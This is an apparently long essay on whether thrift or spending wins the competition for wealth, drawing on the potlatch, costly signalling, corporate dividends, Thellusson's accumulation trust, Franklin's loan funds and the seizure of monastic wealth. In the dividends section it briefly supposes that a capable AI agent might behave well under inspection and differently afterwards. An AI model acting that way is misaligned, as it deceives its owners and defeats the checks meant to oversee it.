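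Rank could bring productive assets. Some names carried title to fishing sites, and guests who accepted a host's gifts could not later dispute his claims. When two chiefs claimed the same place, each tried to give away or destroy more than the other could match, and the loser had to drop his claim. A chief who burned his blankets could therefore win a fishing ground that a thriftier rival had wanted. The winner gained only what the loser gave up, but selection depends only on how owners fare relative to one another.

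It is harder to say whether the display was worth the wealth spent on it. In the winter of 1894–95, Boas recorded the sale of a copper, an engraved metal plate that stood for a large number of blankets. The buyer first offered 1,000 blankets. The seller's chiefs asked for 200 more, then 400, then another 1,000. The seller lay silent with his face covered until the buyer added 600. Canoes and ceremonial gifts brought the total to 4,000, and the seller accepted. The buyer then complained that the seller had settled too soon, as if the seller thought poorly of him, and added another 200.

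The total price was worth about $2,100. The seller had to distribute it among his people the next day, after paying his debts. The buyer gained a reputation for wealth and a copper he could resell. Boas thought coppers usually rose in value with each sale, but his list from 1893 gives a price of 7,500 blankets for a copper with almost the same name. If it was the same copper, its resale value was less dependable than his general account implies.

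### Peace, insurance and the ban

Anthropologists have interpreted the potlatch in many other ways. Ruth Benedict saw megalomania in it, while Helen Codere saw a substitute for war. Wayne Suttles, Andrew Vayda and Stuart Piddocke thought it moved food from groups with plenty to groups in need. Irving Goldman considered it a religious event. Angelbeck (2018), in *"Flatten the enemy", "Fighting with Property", "Interest-Bearing Investments"*, contrasts the scholarly emphasis on conspicuous consumption and warfare with Indigenous views of the ceremony. Four delegates who went to Ottawa to defend the potlatch told the government that it wasted nothing and helped feed people who would otherwise have been destitute.

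Johnsen, an economist, combines the readings about war and food. Salmon runs varied from river to river. A group whose run failed had little to lose by raiding a more fortunate neighbour. The neighbour, busy with its catch, had a lot to lose by fighting, so it was better off paying the raiders to stay away. Their fortunes might reverse the next year, so the payments could go in both directions, and Johnsen thinks they developed into the potlatch.

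To see how much such an arrangement could help, suppose a village's wealth grows by 60% in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its average growth is 10% a year, but a good year and a bad year together leave it with 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of what it had, so over time it loses about 2% a year. Now suppose two villages on different rivers pool their wealth every winter and divide it equally. When one has a good year and the other a bad one, both end up with 1.1 times what they had. Four typical years, one good for both villages, two mixed and one bad for both, multiply their wealth by 1.6 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.16, or about 3.8% growth a year. The luckier village sometimes gives away nearly a third of its wealth, but over time both villages end up richer than one that keeps everything.

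*How the Potlatch Contributed to Fisheries Management* (1996) suggests that the duty to give wealth away also discouraged overfishing. A chief who must share most of an extra catch has less reason to take fish needed for spawning.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. In 1967 Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer rejected the idea that potlatches relieved hunger among the southern Kwakiutl. Johnsen himself calls the evidence for another hypothesis, that the potlatch worked as a banking system, preliminary and casual. Lavish potlatches also don't prove that giving made people rich, because people may have given more when they were already richer. The largest potlatches came in the nineteenth century, when epidemics had left fewer people to share the coast's resources and trade with Europeans had raised the price of its exports.

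The Canadian ban might have shown whether potlatches paid for themselves, since it forced people to stop holding them. Parliament outlawed the potlatch through an amendment to the Indian Act, in force from 1885 to 1951. Enforcement was weak at first. When officials made their first arrest in 1889, the chief justice of British Columbia released the prisoner and complained that the law did not define the offence. Enforcement became much stricter after 1918, when Indian agents gained summary powers. After a raid on a large potlatch in 1921, the authorities charged 45 people and sent 20 to prison.

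The tribes became poorer, and Johnsen blames the potlatch ban for part of this. But in the same decades they lost land and much of their salmon to settlers, so nobody can separate the effect of the ban from the effect of those losses.

The potlatch ban shows that the goodwill a spender buys has value only while other people honour it. Boas objected in 1898 that abolishing the potlatch would destroy the savings of a generation, because people had given their property away and were counting on its return. A chief who had stored his blankets instead would still have had them.

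Most modern owners have even less reason to give gifts as insurance. The village in the example had all its wealth in one river, but an owner who can invest in many different assets gets the same protection without giving anything away.

### What a peacock's tail proves

Rank at a potlatch depended on a display of wealth, and biologists have a theory of why such displays might be convincing. The peacock's tail had troubled Darwin because it seemed to hinder survival. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that peahens can trust the tail as a sign of strength because only a strong bird can survive the hindrance. *The Peacock Fallacy* (Mendoza Straffon, 2021) describes how others then applied the idea to human art and music.

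A costly signal is an expense that convinces others of a hidden quality because those who lack the quality could not profitably bear the expense. Many biologists doubted that Zahavi's argument worked until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In Grafen's model, males differ in quality and choose how much to advertise, and females infer quality from the advertising. He showed that honest advertising can be stable if extra advertising harms a low-quality male more, relative to what he gains by it, than it harms a high-quality one.

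Suppose one business owner is sound and another is close to bankruptcy, and either would gain 6 from being trusted. Each unit of display costs the sound owner 1 and the shaky owner 3, because the shaky owner must borrow at a high rate to pay for it. Three units cost the sound owner 3, leaving him a net gain of 3. They would cost the shaky owner 9, more than trust is worth to him, so he doesn't imitate the sound owner. Lenders can therefore trust an owner who buys three units.

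Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that an honest signaller can be believed without spending anything, and that Grafen's model never vindicated Zahavi. The shaky owner's cost of 9 is what keeps the signal honest, and lenders could have believed the sound owner just as well if the display had cost him nothing instead of 3. Penn and Számadó also pointed out that the males in Grafen's model spend only as much as it benefits them to spend. That is an efficient investment, whereas Zahavi had claimed that signals work because they are wasteful.

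Their criticism seems right. If a signal stays honest as long as cheats can't afford to copy it, owners who need to be trusted don't have to keep wasting money. They will look for signals that cost honest people little, and those who find them will outgrow those who keep giving feasts.

The evidence from peacocks is mixed. Marion Petrie and colleagues studied a group at Whipsnade Park in England and reported in 1991 that, in 10 of 11 courtships that ended in mating, the hen chose the male with the most eyespots among those she had visited. The number of eyespots accounted for over half of the variation in the males' mating success, which is a fair guide to how many offspring they have because peacocks do nothing to raise their young. Yet a Japanese team that observed 268 matings over seven years found no such preference, a result that Mendoza Straffon also cites.

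Display can reverse selection for reinvestment only if it brings in money. Even if a peacock's tail attracts mates, that would not show that display makes an owner rich, because the peacock risks its life to gain offspring. An owner who buys a yacht to attract a partner may succeed and end up with a smaller fortune to divide among more children.

Mendoza Straffon prefers an older account of human display, by the economist Thorstein Veblen, in which people spend conspicuously to gain prestige. Prestige can bring in money through better deals and better-connected friends, but it is relative. If every sound owner puts on the same display, none stands out, and each spends only to avoid looking unsound.

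### Why firms give money back

A dividend is money that a firm pays to its shareholders. A firm that pays none keeps all its profit as retained earnings, and so seems to be the corporate version of a pure reinvestor. Yet most large, established firms pay dividends, and many raise money from outside investors in the same years, which seems self-defeating.

In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani proved that in an idealized market, with no taxes and a fixed investment plan, dividends don't change shareholders' wealth. If the firm keeps a dollar and invests it well, the shares are worth a dollar more. Two later arguments start from the possibility that managers won't invest it well.

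Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1984 that dividends keep managers under scrutiny. Individual shareholders have little reason to monitor a firm, since each would bear the whole cost and get only a small share of the benefit. Banks and new investors do look closely before they hand over money. A firm that pays out its cash has to go back to them regularly for more, and existing shareholders benefit from the scrutiny.

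In 1986, the financial economist Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has paid for every project worth more than it costs. He argued that managers tend to spend this cash on projects worth less than they cost, because they are tempted to make their firms larger. His main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring even though the returns were below the cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon went into office machines.

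Suppose a firm earns $100 million and can invest $60 million of it in projects that return 15% a year. If the managers spend the other $40 million expanding the firm at a 2% return, the new investments bring in $9.8 million a year. If they pay out the $40 million and shareholders invest it elsewhere at 10%, the total is $13 million, so the owners' wealth grows faster even though the firm grows more slowly. The shareholders could even spend $10 million of their dividend on themselves and the total would still be higher, at $12 million.

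The same distrust makes outside capital expensive. If investors want a 10% return and expect managers to waste a fifth of a project's profit, they will fund only projects that earn at least 12.5%. If regular dividends persuade them that managers will waste only a twentieth, about 10.5% is enough, and the firm can fund more projects. Jensen preferred debt to dividends as a way to earn that trust, because managers can cut dividends the next year, while a firm that stops paying interest can end up in bankruptcy court.

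Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny tested two versions of the argument in 2000, using data on more than 4,000 companies in 33 countries. In the first, shareholders extract dividends when the law gives them the power to do so, so payouts should be higher in countries that protect small shareholders well. In the second, managers pay dividends voluntarily to earn a good reputation, so payouts should be higher where protection is poor, because firms there need a good reputation more.

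The results supported the first version. Companies paid out more in countries with strong protection, most of which have legal systems derived from English common law. In those countries, fast-growing companies also paid out less than slow-growing ones, as if shareholders who trusted the courts were willing to wait for their money while a firm had good uses for it.

This comparison of countries cannot prove that the law caused the difference, since common-law countries also differ in other ways, such as tending to have larger stock markets. It also did not test whether dividends made firms or their owners grow faster. But it counts against the idea that dividends are mainly a display, like a peacock's tail, because the companies with the most reason to prove themselves did not pay the most.

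It also suggests that reinvestment does best where owners can get their money back. Shareholders who can demand a payout let promising firms keep their profits, and a manager they trust may not have to pay them anything. Berkshire Hathaway paid just one dividend, in 1967, during the six decades that Warren Buffett ran it, and it became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Audits instead of feasts

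Bostrom raises the possibility that play, art and even consciousness might persist among technologically mature minds as displays that advertise useful qualities, but he gives reasons not to count on it. One is that much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and advanced minds may reproduce by copying themselves. Another is that auditors could verify a claim by direct inspection, much as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Like a display, an audit would be hard to fake, but an honest client would need few resources to pass it.

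The third reason is different in kind, because it concerns whether display would be worth having if it did survive. Bostrom cites the destruction of property at potlatches as a signal that benefits nobody, and contrasts the nightingale's song with the toad's croak. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes competition will leave room for music, but it has no bearing on who ends up owning the most.

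Auditing threatens the spender most. The owner who spends a tenth of his income on display earns 13% and grows at 11.7%. If an audit costing 0.5% of income won him the same trust, he would grow at 12.9%. Once such audits exist, the feast-giver again grows more slowly than someone more frugal. The potlatch was itself partly an audit. Boas noted that the Kwakiutl had no writing, so they contracted and repaid their debts in front of witnesses. A written ledger could have recorded those debts for the price of the paper.

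Dividends are a useful test of Bostrom's argument because firms already have auditors and don't court mates. His first two reasons therefore imply that firms should have little use for costly signals, yet they still pay out enormous sums. One explanation is that cash is harder to fake than an entry in the accounts. But a Ponzi scheme also pays its investors, using money from newcomers, so payouts don't prove profit either.

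A better explanation is that a dividend takes cash out of managers' control, which an audit cannot do. Auditors check what a firm owns and what it has done, but the shareholders in Jensen's account worry about how managers will spend the firm's cash next year. Accurate accounts showing a billion dollars in the bank would increase that worry. Easterbrook's version is more vulnerable to Bostrom's argument, because if the benefit of dividends lies in regular inspection, shareholders could pay for the inspection directly and let the firm keep its money.

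AI agents might weaken Jensen's version too. Nobody can inspect a manager's future decisions, but an agent's owner might be able to test how it would act in many situations, or bind it to a rule against bad projects. Trammell and Patel expect agents to be easier to bind than people. If they are right, owners could let their agents retain all profits, and one of the best reasons for paying them out would disappear. But if a capable agent behaves well under inspection and differently afterwards, owners will want their cash back for the same reason that shareholders do now. Payouts may well last longer than feasts, because an agent's wealth is much easier to check than its future behavior.

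### When spending counts as investment

A defender of the original claim can answer all of this by defining reinvestment more broadly. Under that definition, a host whose feast brings in more than it costs has invested in goodwill. Until 2013, American statisticians treated research and development mostly as a current expense in the national accounts. They now count it as investment because it produces knowledge that earns income for years. A reputation can also earn income for years. The section on birds treats upkeep as reinvestment for a similar reason.

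If "investment" means any outlay that increases growth, then "those who invest the most will own the most" means little more than that those who grow fastest will become largest. The claim about thrift was more interesting because it could have been false, and it is false in the example of the 13% return, where the frugal owner ends the century with 15% of the total.

A narrower version avoids this circularity by counting an expense as investment only if, judged before the results are in, the owner would grow more slowly without it. The owner who spent 30% of his income would have grown more slowly if he had cut the first 10%, but faster if he had cut the other 20%. By this test, the first 10% was investment and the rest was consumption, regardless of what he enjoyed about either. A rival who spends only the first 10% will outgrow both him and an owner who reinvests everything.

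The claim therefore holds if it is about growth rather than thrift. The largest owners may hold feasts, pay dividends and endow concert halls for as long as these bring in more than they cost. But selection still works against spending that brings an owner only enjoyment, and against even a profitable feast once someone finds a cheaper way to attract the same guests.

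## Thellusson's will and the laws against endless accumulation

An owner can reinvest all his life and still have an heir who spends everything. To prevent that, he can leave his wealth in an accumulation trust, whose trustees must reinvest all its income for a set period instead of paying it to anyone. Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker who died in 1797, created the most notorious trust of this kind. It was legal and lasted almost 60 years, but ended with less money than it started with.

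### Nine lives

Thellusson came from a Swiss banking family and moved to England in 1760 with £12,000. He left about £800,000 at his death, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), so his fortune grew by about 12% a year. He provided for his widow and children and put the rest, around £600,000, in trust. That was more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790.

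The trustees had to buy land with the income until Thellusson's three sons were dead, along with any grandsons and grandsons' children born or conceived in his lifetime. Nine people met this description, including twins who were in the womb when he died. When the last of the nine died, the trustees would divide the fund among the eldest male descendants of the three sons. The family's lawyer complained that "no one, who had ever breathed the same air with him, could inherit."

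A calculation in the report of the first court case explains the alarm. If the last survivor lived for 70 years and the fund earned 5% a year, it would exceed £19 million. The arithmetic was sound, since growth from £600,000 to £19 million in 70 years requires a return of just over 5%. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) gives other estimates as high as £38.4 million.

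Thellusson's family went to court nine months after his death. The court had to decide whether he had broken the rule against perpetuities, which judges had developed since the 1680s to stop owners from tying up property indefinitely. A gift *vests* when it is settled who has the right to it, even if the money comes later. Under the rule, a gift is void unless it is certain to vest, if it vests at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson's heirs would be known as soon as the last of the nine died, so he had stayed within the limit without needing the extra 21 years.

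The Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, thought the will unkind but upheld it in 1799. The House of Lords upheld it too in 1805. Lord Eldon, who had succeeded Loughborough, reasoned that an owner who is allowed to leave the title undecided for a certain period is also allowed to let the income accumulate for that period.

### Where the millions went

The last of the nine died in 1856, and in 1859 the House of Lords settled a final dispute over who the heirs were. By then the fund was worth little more than half a million pounds. The accumulation ended about ten years sooner than the projection had assumed, but at 5% a year the fund would still have reached £10.7 million by 1856.

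Legal historians usually blame the lawyers for the estate's slow growth. The Scottish Law Commission cites the historian Patrick Polden's estimate that the litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. In 1831 Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, joked that the Court of Chancery, which supervised the estate, had made the accumulation harmless to the state. By his figures, the estate's yearly income had risen only from nearly £20,000 to just over £22,000 in 33 years.

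Legal costs of £150,000 cannot explain a shortfall of £10 million, however. A low return matters much more. If the £20,000 was the income on the whole £600,000, the fund was earning 3.3% when it began:

| Assumption | Value in 1856 |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | £10.7 million |
| 3.3% a year | £4.2 million |
| 3.3% a year, less £150,000 of legal costs spread evenly | £3.7 million |
| Actual value, in 1859 | little over £0.5 million |

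That still leaves about £3 million missing. Sitkoff points to the fees and commissions that trusts pay and outright owners do not, and to trust law's old preference for mortgages and bonds over investments with higher returns. The trustees may also have bought land at bad prices, or held cash while waiting for the court's permission to use it.

A fund that spends nothing grows faster than a fortune whose owner spends some of the income, even if both earn the same return. Sitkoff overlooks this when he argues that an accumulation trust can amass a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments. But at a 5% return, the fund's advantage over someone who spends a fifth of his income is only one percentage point a year, so it disappears if the fund loses 1% of its capital each year to fees and idle cash. Thellusson's trust lost more than 3% a year. A relative who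 had inherited the £600,000, earned 3.3% a year and spent a fifth of the income would have had £2.8 million in 1856, about five times as much as the trust.

### The Accumulations Act 1800

Parliament did not wait to see how the trust would turn out. Loughborough had said that as a judge he could not make new law, so within months of his ruling he introduced a bill. It passed by 50 votes to 3 and became law in July 1800. It left Thellusson's own will alone, but in future an owner could order income to accumulate for only one of four periods:

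- the owner's own life;
- 21 years from the owner's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb when the owner died;
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if he or she were an adult.

After that, the income went to whoever would have received it if the owner had never ordered the accumulation.

Thellusson's will satisfied the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long ownership can remain undecided. It would have broken the Act, which capped selection for reinvestment by limiting how long trustees could accumulate income instead of paying it out. If the Act had applied to him and his trustees had chosen the 21-year period, a fund earning 5% would have grown to about £1.7 million and then begun to pay out its income.

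Supporters of the bill feared that others would copy Thellusson. Loughborough told the Lords that several lawyers already had instructions to draw up similar wills. Lord Hawkesbury worried that one person might come to own too much, "to the danger and injury of the State". Land brought political power, and the Thellussons were already acquiring both. The eldest son had bought a seat in the House of Commons in 1795 and became a peer in 1806. Many people also thought it callous to enrich unborn descendants at the expense of living children.

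The economic objection, that accumulation would withdraw money from the economy, fared worse. When somebody raised it during the litigation, Mr Justice Lawrence replied that he would take it seriously only if the trustees locked the rents in an iron chest. When they bought land instead, the sellers received the money.

The alarm spread to America, where several states copied the Act and New York adopted a stricter law. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge feared that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state".

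### Franklin's loans

Benjamin Franklin had tried something similar with much less money. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% to young craftsmen. According to *The Last Page*, he expected each fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years, when each city would spend £100,000 of it on public works. He expected the rest to grow to £4,061,000 (around $7 million at the 1990 exchange rate) by the end of the second century, when city and state would share it.

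In 1990 Boston's fund had more than $4.6 million and Philadelphia's had $2.3 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*, which blames defaults, incompetence and graft in both cities. The $520,000 that some accounts give for Philadelphia was only the city's share, and about $1.5 million went to the state, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* Franklin had also expected a steady supply of young craftsmen who needed loans, but the apprenticeship system that produced them declined.

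Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's by 1890 and five times as large half a century later. BenefitsPRO (2017) reports that a Boston banker credited the city's success in "keeping the politicians out". That may explain Boston's lead in the first century, but not why its fund was only twice as large as Philadelphia's by 1990.

Philadelphia's fund held $172,350 in 1907, and $133,076 of that went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so grew to $2.3 million by 1990, or about 5% a year, the rate Franklin had assumed. Boston's fund grew by only about 3.5% a year between 1959 and 1990. One possible reason for the difference is that Philadelphia lent most of its money as mortgages from 1940, though the source for this is a blog post, *People in the 1990s had their mortgages financed thanks to Benjamin Franklin* (2013). In both cities, much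 of the growth in the twentieth century reflected inflation.

### Trusts for the year 2444

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, thought that governments could fund themselves from endowments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he put modest sums into five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania that were to last between 500 and 1,000 years. The first was to end in 2444. Each year its trustees would pay part of the income to a Unitarian church association and reinvest the rest. The church association's share began at one five-hundredth and rose by the same amount every year, so the trust would still have been reinvesting 90% of its income after 50 years.

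The New York Times warned in 1961 that one of Holdeen's thousand-year trusts "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest* (2011) replies that the fund's size has to be compared with that of the economy, which also grows. Suppose a fund starts with a millionth of a nation's wealth and lasts for 500 years. If it outgrows the rest of that wealth by one percentage point a year, it ends up with about 0.015% of the total. A lead of two points gives it 2%, and a lead of three gives it 77%. The warning was reasonable only if the trustees could keep up a lead of nearly three points for several centuries.

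The tax authorities spent decades challenging the trusts and lost in 1975, according to a press account quoted by Mises Wire. The church had consented to the scheme while Holdeen was alive, but after his death in 1967 it sued for the income and won.

Charities are exempt from the rule against perpetuities, so the Pennsylvania courts needed another reason to intervene. They had found one in the case of Frank James, who left about $50,000 in 1960 for the upkeep of some Masonic homes. For 400 years, his trustees were to hand over half of the income every 20 years, and later three quarters, and add the rest to the capital. At a 3% return the fund would have reached about $16 million, and at 6%, $19 billion. In *James Estate*, Justice Roberts (1964) held for the state's supreme court that the accumulation of charitable income must be reasonable. He found this accumulation unreasonable because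 James had given no purpose for the delay, it deprived people in need now, and nobody can foresee what society will need even two generations ahead. The court ordered the trustees to pay out the income as it came in.

Roberts quoted a lower-court judge who contrasted James's money, which would "lie idle for 400 years", with Franklin's, which was always out on loan. Economically, the two differ little, because James's trustees would have invested the money and somebody would have used it. The contrast makes sense only for the charitable benefit, since Franklin's loans helped young craftsmen all along, whereas James's reinvested income would have helped no Masons until the twenty-fourth century.

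When Holdeen's case reached the same court, his trusts had grown to more than $12 million by one estimate, and even his trustees no longer defended the full terms. Roberts (1979), in *Trust of Holdeen*, ruled that the orders to accumulate had been void from the day Holdeen gave them. Holdeen had foreseen this and named the church to receive any income the trustees could not lawfully keep, so all the accumulated income went to the church.

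### Removing the limits

Since the 1980s many governments have loosened or abolished their limits on accumulation. In England and Wales, trustees of private trusts created since April 2010 may accumulate income for as long as the trust lasts, according to HMRC's *Legal background to trusts & estates*, though the gift must normally vest within 125 years. Parliament kept a limit for charities, usually 21 years. At a 5% return, a fund that accumulates all its income grows 2.8-fold in 21 years and about 450-fold in 125.

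In 2010 the Scottish Law Commission proposed to abolish Scotland's fixed limits too, and to let a court alter any private trust after 25 years if circumstances had materially changed. The Commission worried more about dead owners controlling property in conditions they could not have foreseen than about vast fortunes. It noted that South Africa had never limited accumulation and did not seem to have suffered. The Scottish Parliament legislated in 2024.

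In 1986 Congress exempted a large amount of wealth held in trust from federal taxes on transfers between generations. This gave families a reason to keep property in trust as long as possible, and states began changing their laws to attract this property. Sitkoff counts twenty states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts by 2005, and estimates that about $100 billion moved to such states through 2003. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) describes a fashion for trusts that can last 1,000 years or forever.

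A perpetual trust may keep its capital but pay out all its income, in which case it reinvests nothing. Sitkoff nevertheless expects perpetual trusts to accumulate income more often than ordinary ones. The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) discusses the family trust of Wellington Burt of Michigan, which kept an estate of $40 million to $90 million out of his near descendants' hands from 1919 until 2011.

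### Law, costs and heirs

Low returns and high costs did the most damage to Thellusson's fund and Franklin's. The law stopped accumulation outright only in the two Pennsylvania cases, and in both the beneficiary went to court for the money. Thellusson's family wanted their money just as badly but had no law to support them, so they only added to the trust's costs. Living claimants seem to be the most dependable opponents of an accumulation trust, but they need a court willing to help them.

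The Act of 1800 presumably deterred some owners from writing wills like Thellusson's, so judging the law by a few famous trusts may understate its effect. But the Scottish Law Commission notes that others went on ordering longer accumulations than the Act allowed, out of ignorance or stubbornness.

Costs would matter much less in an economy where capital earned 50% a year. The trust's lead over the same spender would then be ten points, and losing about three points a year, as Thellusson's trust did, would leave most of that lead intact. Software trustees might also cost less. A 21-year limit would still end the accumulation, but by then the fund would have grown about 5,000-fold. To limit growth to the 2.8-fold that the Act allowed at 5%, Parliament would have to cut the period to two and a half years.

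The Act restricted only the orders that people gave to trustees, so it did not limit living owners. Thellusson himself had been free to reinvest every penny until he died. An AI agent that owned property outright and never died could keep reinvesting without a trust, so a limit like this would not apply to it.

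## Monasteries, temples and the seizure of accumulated wealth

Monasteries and temples kept their land when individual monks died, and no heir could squander it or sue for a share. They rarely sold land, and donors kept giving them more. Outwardly, they are the closest thing in history to pure reinvestors. In both England and China they became very rich, and then rulers took much of what they owned.

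### The dead hand

England had 35 monasteries just before the Norman Conquest in 1066. Patrons founded about 600 in the following century, and by 1535 England and Wales had 825, as Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015) report in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*. A patron gave the monks a site and enough land to provide an income, and they prayed for him in return. The monks could not legally sell the land.

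Heldring and colleagues say in one place that the monasteries owned about a third of England, but elsewhere they include cathedrals and parish churches in that third. The second version is more credible, because they also estimate that the Church and Crown together held 25–35% of the land in 1436.

Each gift of land to a monastery cost the king money. When an ordinary landholder died, his heir owed payments to the lord above him, who was often the king. A monastery never died, so the land it held stopped producing these payments. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand", and the Statutes of Mortmain of 1279 and 1290 prohibited such gifts. Kings weakened the ban by selling licences that allowed them. Even so, new endowments had nearly ceased by about 1300, and patrons began paying for private chapels in churches instead. Unlike the Act that followed Thellusson's will,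 which limited how long trustees could reinvest, the mortmain laws limited what a religious house could acquire.

In 1534 Henry VIII declared himself head of the English Church and ordered a survey of its income, the Valor Ecclesiasticus, which listed every manor that each monastery owned. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament transferred all the monasteries to the Crown. Many surrendered peacefully, and the Crown gave the monks and nuns pensions.

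Henry first meant to keep the land and live off it, but soon sold it to pay for a war with France. The usual price was 20 years' income, so a manor that brought in £10 a year cost £200. He was giving up a 5% return for money that he spent on fighting, and the Crown's gains therefore did not last. By 1688 Church and Crown together held only 5–10% of the land. The gentry, the landowners below the aristocracy, had raised their share from 25% to 45–50%, while the share of the great landowners had barely changed.

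### Mills, loans and offerings in China

Chinese Buddhist temples ran businesses as well as collecting gifts. The fullest accounts come from Dunhuang, an oasis town in the north-west, and Gernet used them in *Buddhism in Chinese Society* (1995, first published in French in 1956). In 896 one monastery there took in about 64 *shih* (a measure of volume) of wheat, with 58 from its mills, 2 from its land and less than 4 from offerings. Other monasteries earned a good deal by lending grain. In 907 a peasant who could not repay a monk three *shih* of grain gave him the use of a quarter of a hectare for two years, and still had to pay the tax on the land. Monks could own land themselves, and much of it eventually passed to their monasteries.

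The most famous temple fund was the Inexhaustible Treasury at the Huadu monastery in the capital, Chang'an. A Buddhist sect called the School of the Three Stages set it up in the early seventh century. Each New Year, wealthy believers brought cartloads of money and silk, and the sect urged the poor to give every day, even if only a tenth of a copper coin. The treasury made loans to believers without written contracts. Gernet thinks nearly all its wealth came from gifts, rather than from interest as later writers assumed, and that the sect meant to pass the wealth on rather than accumulate it. The treasury divided its funds between repairing monasteries, feeding the hungry and paying for religious services.

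In 713 the emperor prohibited gifts to the Huadu treasury and a similar one in Luoyang, alleging fraud. He then distributed the Huadu treasury's property among the capital's Buddhist and Taoist monasteries, starting with the poorest. This broke up an exceptional fortune but left much of its wealth with religious houses.

The suppression of 845 went much further. Censuses between 842 and 845 counted 260,000 monks and nuns in 4,600 monasteries, and another 100,000 in 40,000 small chapels and hermitages. Emperor Wuzong ordered temples destroyed and monks and nuns returned to ordinary life. His officials proposed turning copper statues and bells into coins and iron statues into farm tools.

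The temples' total wealth is harder to estimate. In 707 an official who was trying to stop the building of temples claimed that Buddhism possessed seven or eight tenths of the empire's wealth. Gernet thinks this is less exaggerated than it looks if one counts buildings and statues, but that is too generous to the official. *Marginal Notes on a Study of Buddhism, Economy and Society in China* (Silk 1999) criticizes Gernet for sometimes adopting the prejudices of his Chinese sources, a warning that applies directly to claims like this one. It also corrects errors of fact and translation, such as Gernet's description of a Sogdian merchant as a Parthian, but errors of that kind do not undermine the figures from the temple accounts.

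### Where the income went

Religious houses did not reinvest everything they received. Gernet thinks the total cost of Buddhism to China is impossible to calculate, but he lists buildings, statues and bells, festivals and charity as the largest expenses, well ahead of feeding the monks. The Ximing monastery, begun in 657, cost 210,000 strings of 1,000 coins each. That would have funded a small monastery whose accounts survive from about 720, and which spent around 200 strings a year, for about a thousand years. One statue cast in 467 used 100,000 pounds of copper. Emperors and rich families paid for much of this, but the temples also spent heavily, and on the great festivals they spent about as much as they received.

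The large monasteries at Dunhuang did keep reserves, with liquid assets worth three or four years' spending. That is prudent, but an institution that had reinvested everything for centuries would have had far more.

The same reasoning applies to England, where a monastery that reinvested everything at 4% from 1300 would have been about 12,000 times as rich by 1535. No monastery came close. The mortmain laws made it hard to put savings into land, and some estates surely lost money, but the monks must also have spent most of their income on buildings, worship, alms and their own comfort.

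Religious houses nevertheless grew, because donors kept adding to estates that nobody divided or sold. A house that spends all its income but receives gifts worth 1% of its wealth each year still grows by 1% a year. Some of the houses' spending helped attract gifts. Gernet calls charity one of the most effective ways for temples to enrich themselves, so it was partly an investment, like a profitable potlatch.

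### How much seizure it takes

The history of the monasteries is therefore better evidence about how secure large fortunes are than about how fast reinvestors grow. A simple model combines the two. Suppose a ruler takes a fraction f of an owner's wealth at unpredictable times, on average λ times a year. Each seizure multiplies the fortune by 1 − f, so it subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of wealth. Over a long period:

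growth rate = reinvestment rate × return + λ × ln(1 − f)

A house that earns 4% a year, reinvests all of it, and loses half its wealth about once every 50 years has a long-run growth rate of about 2.6% a year (4% − 0.02 × 0.69, where 0.69 is ln 2). A rival that earns the same return, pays out a quarter of it, and never suffers a seizure grows at 3%, so it slowly overtakes the first house.

The table gives the average interval between seizures at which the two would tie. If seizures come more often than this, selection for reinvestment reverses.

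| Return | Ruler takes half each time | Ruler takes nine tenths each time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 69 years | 230 years |
| 10% | 28 years | 92 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 18 years |

When returns are high, occasional seizures hardly matter unless they take nearly everything. A total confiscation, like that of the English monasteries, stops an owner from competing at any rate of return because it leaves nothing to reinvest.

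Chinese temples lost less, or recovered better. Gernet describes great suppressions in 574–577, 842–845 and 955, or about one every 190 years. Each would have had to take about 85% of the temples' wealth to cancel a growth lead of one percentage point a year. Nobody knows how much the first suppression destroyed, but the temples had replaced their buildings by the start of the Tang dynasty in 618. In the early eleventh century China had about 459,000 monks and nuns, more than before the suppression of 842–845.

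The formula gives the typical outcome for one house. Suppose many houses reinvest everything, and each loses half its wealth about every 50 years, independently of the others. As a group they grow at 4% − 0.02 × 0.5 = 3%, as fast as the rival, because a few lucky houses escape seizure for a long time and come to own most of the group's wealth. A ruler who robs houses one at a time therefore does less to stop reinvestors from rising than one who robs them all at once.

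Seizure also favours spenders only if it hits them less. If everyone faces the same risk, seizure lowers all growth rates equally and the gap between them does not change. William the Conqueror, for example, took the land of nearly all the Anglo-Saxon nobles after 1066, whatever they did with their incomes. If the risk rises with wealth, seizure caps the largest fortunes. A 4% reinvestor would outgrow the rival until he was rich enough to lose half his wealth every 69 years, and would then only keep pace.

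### Why rulers chose monasteries

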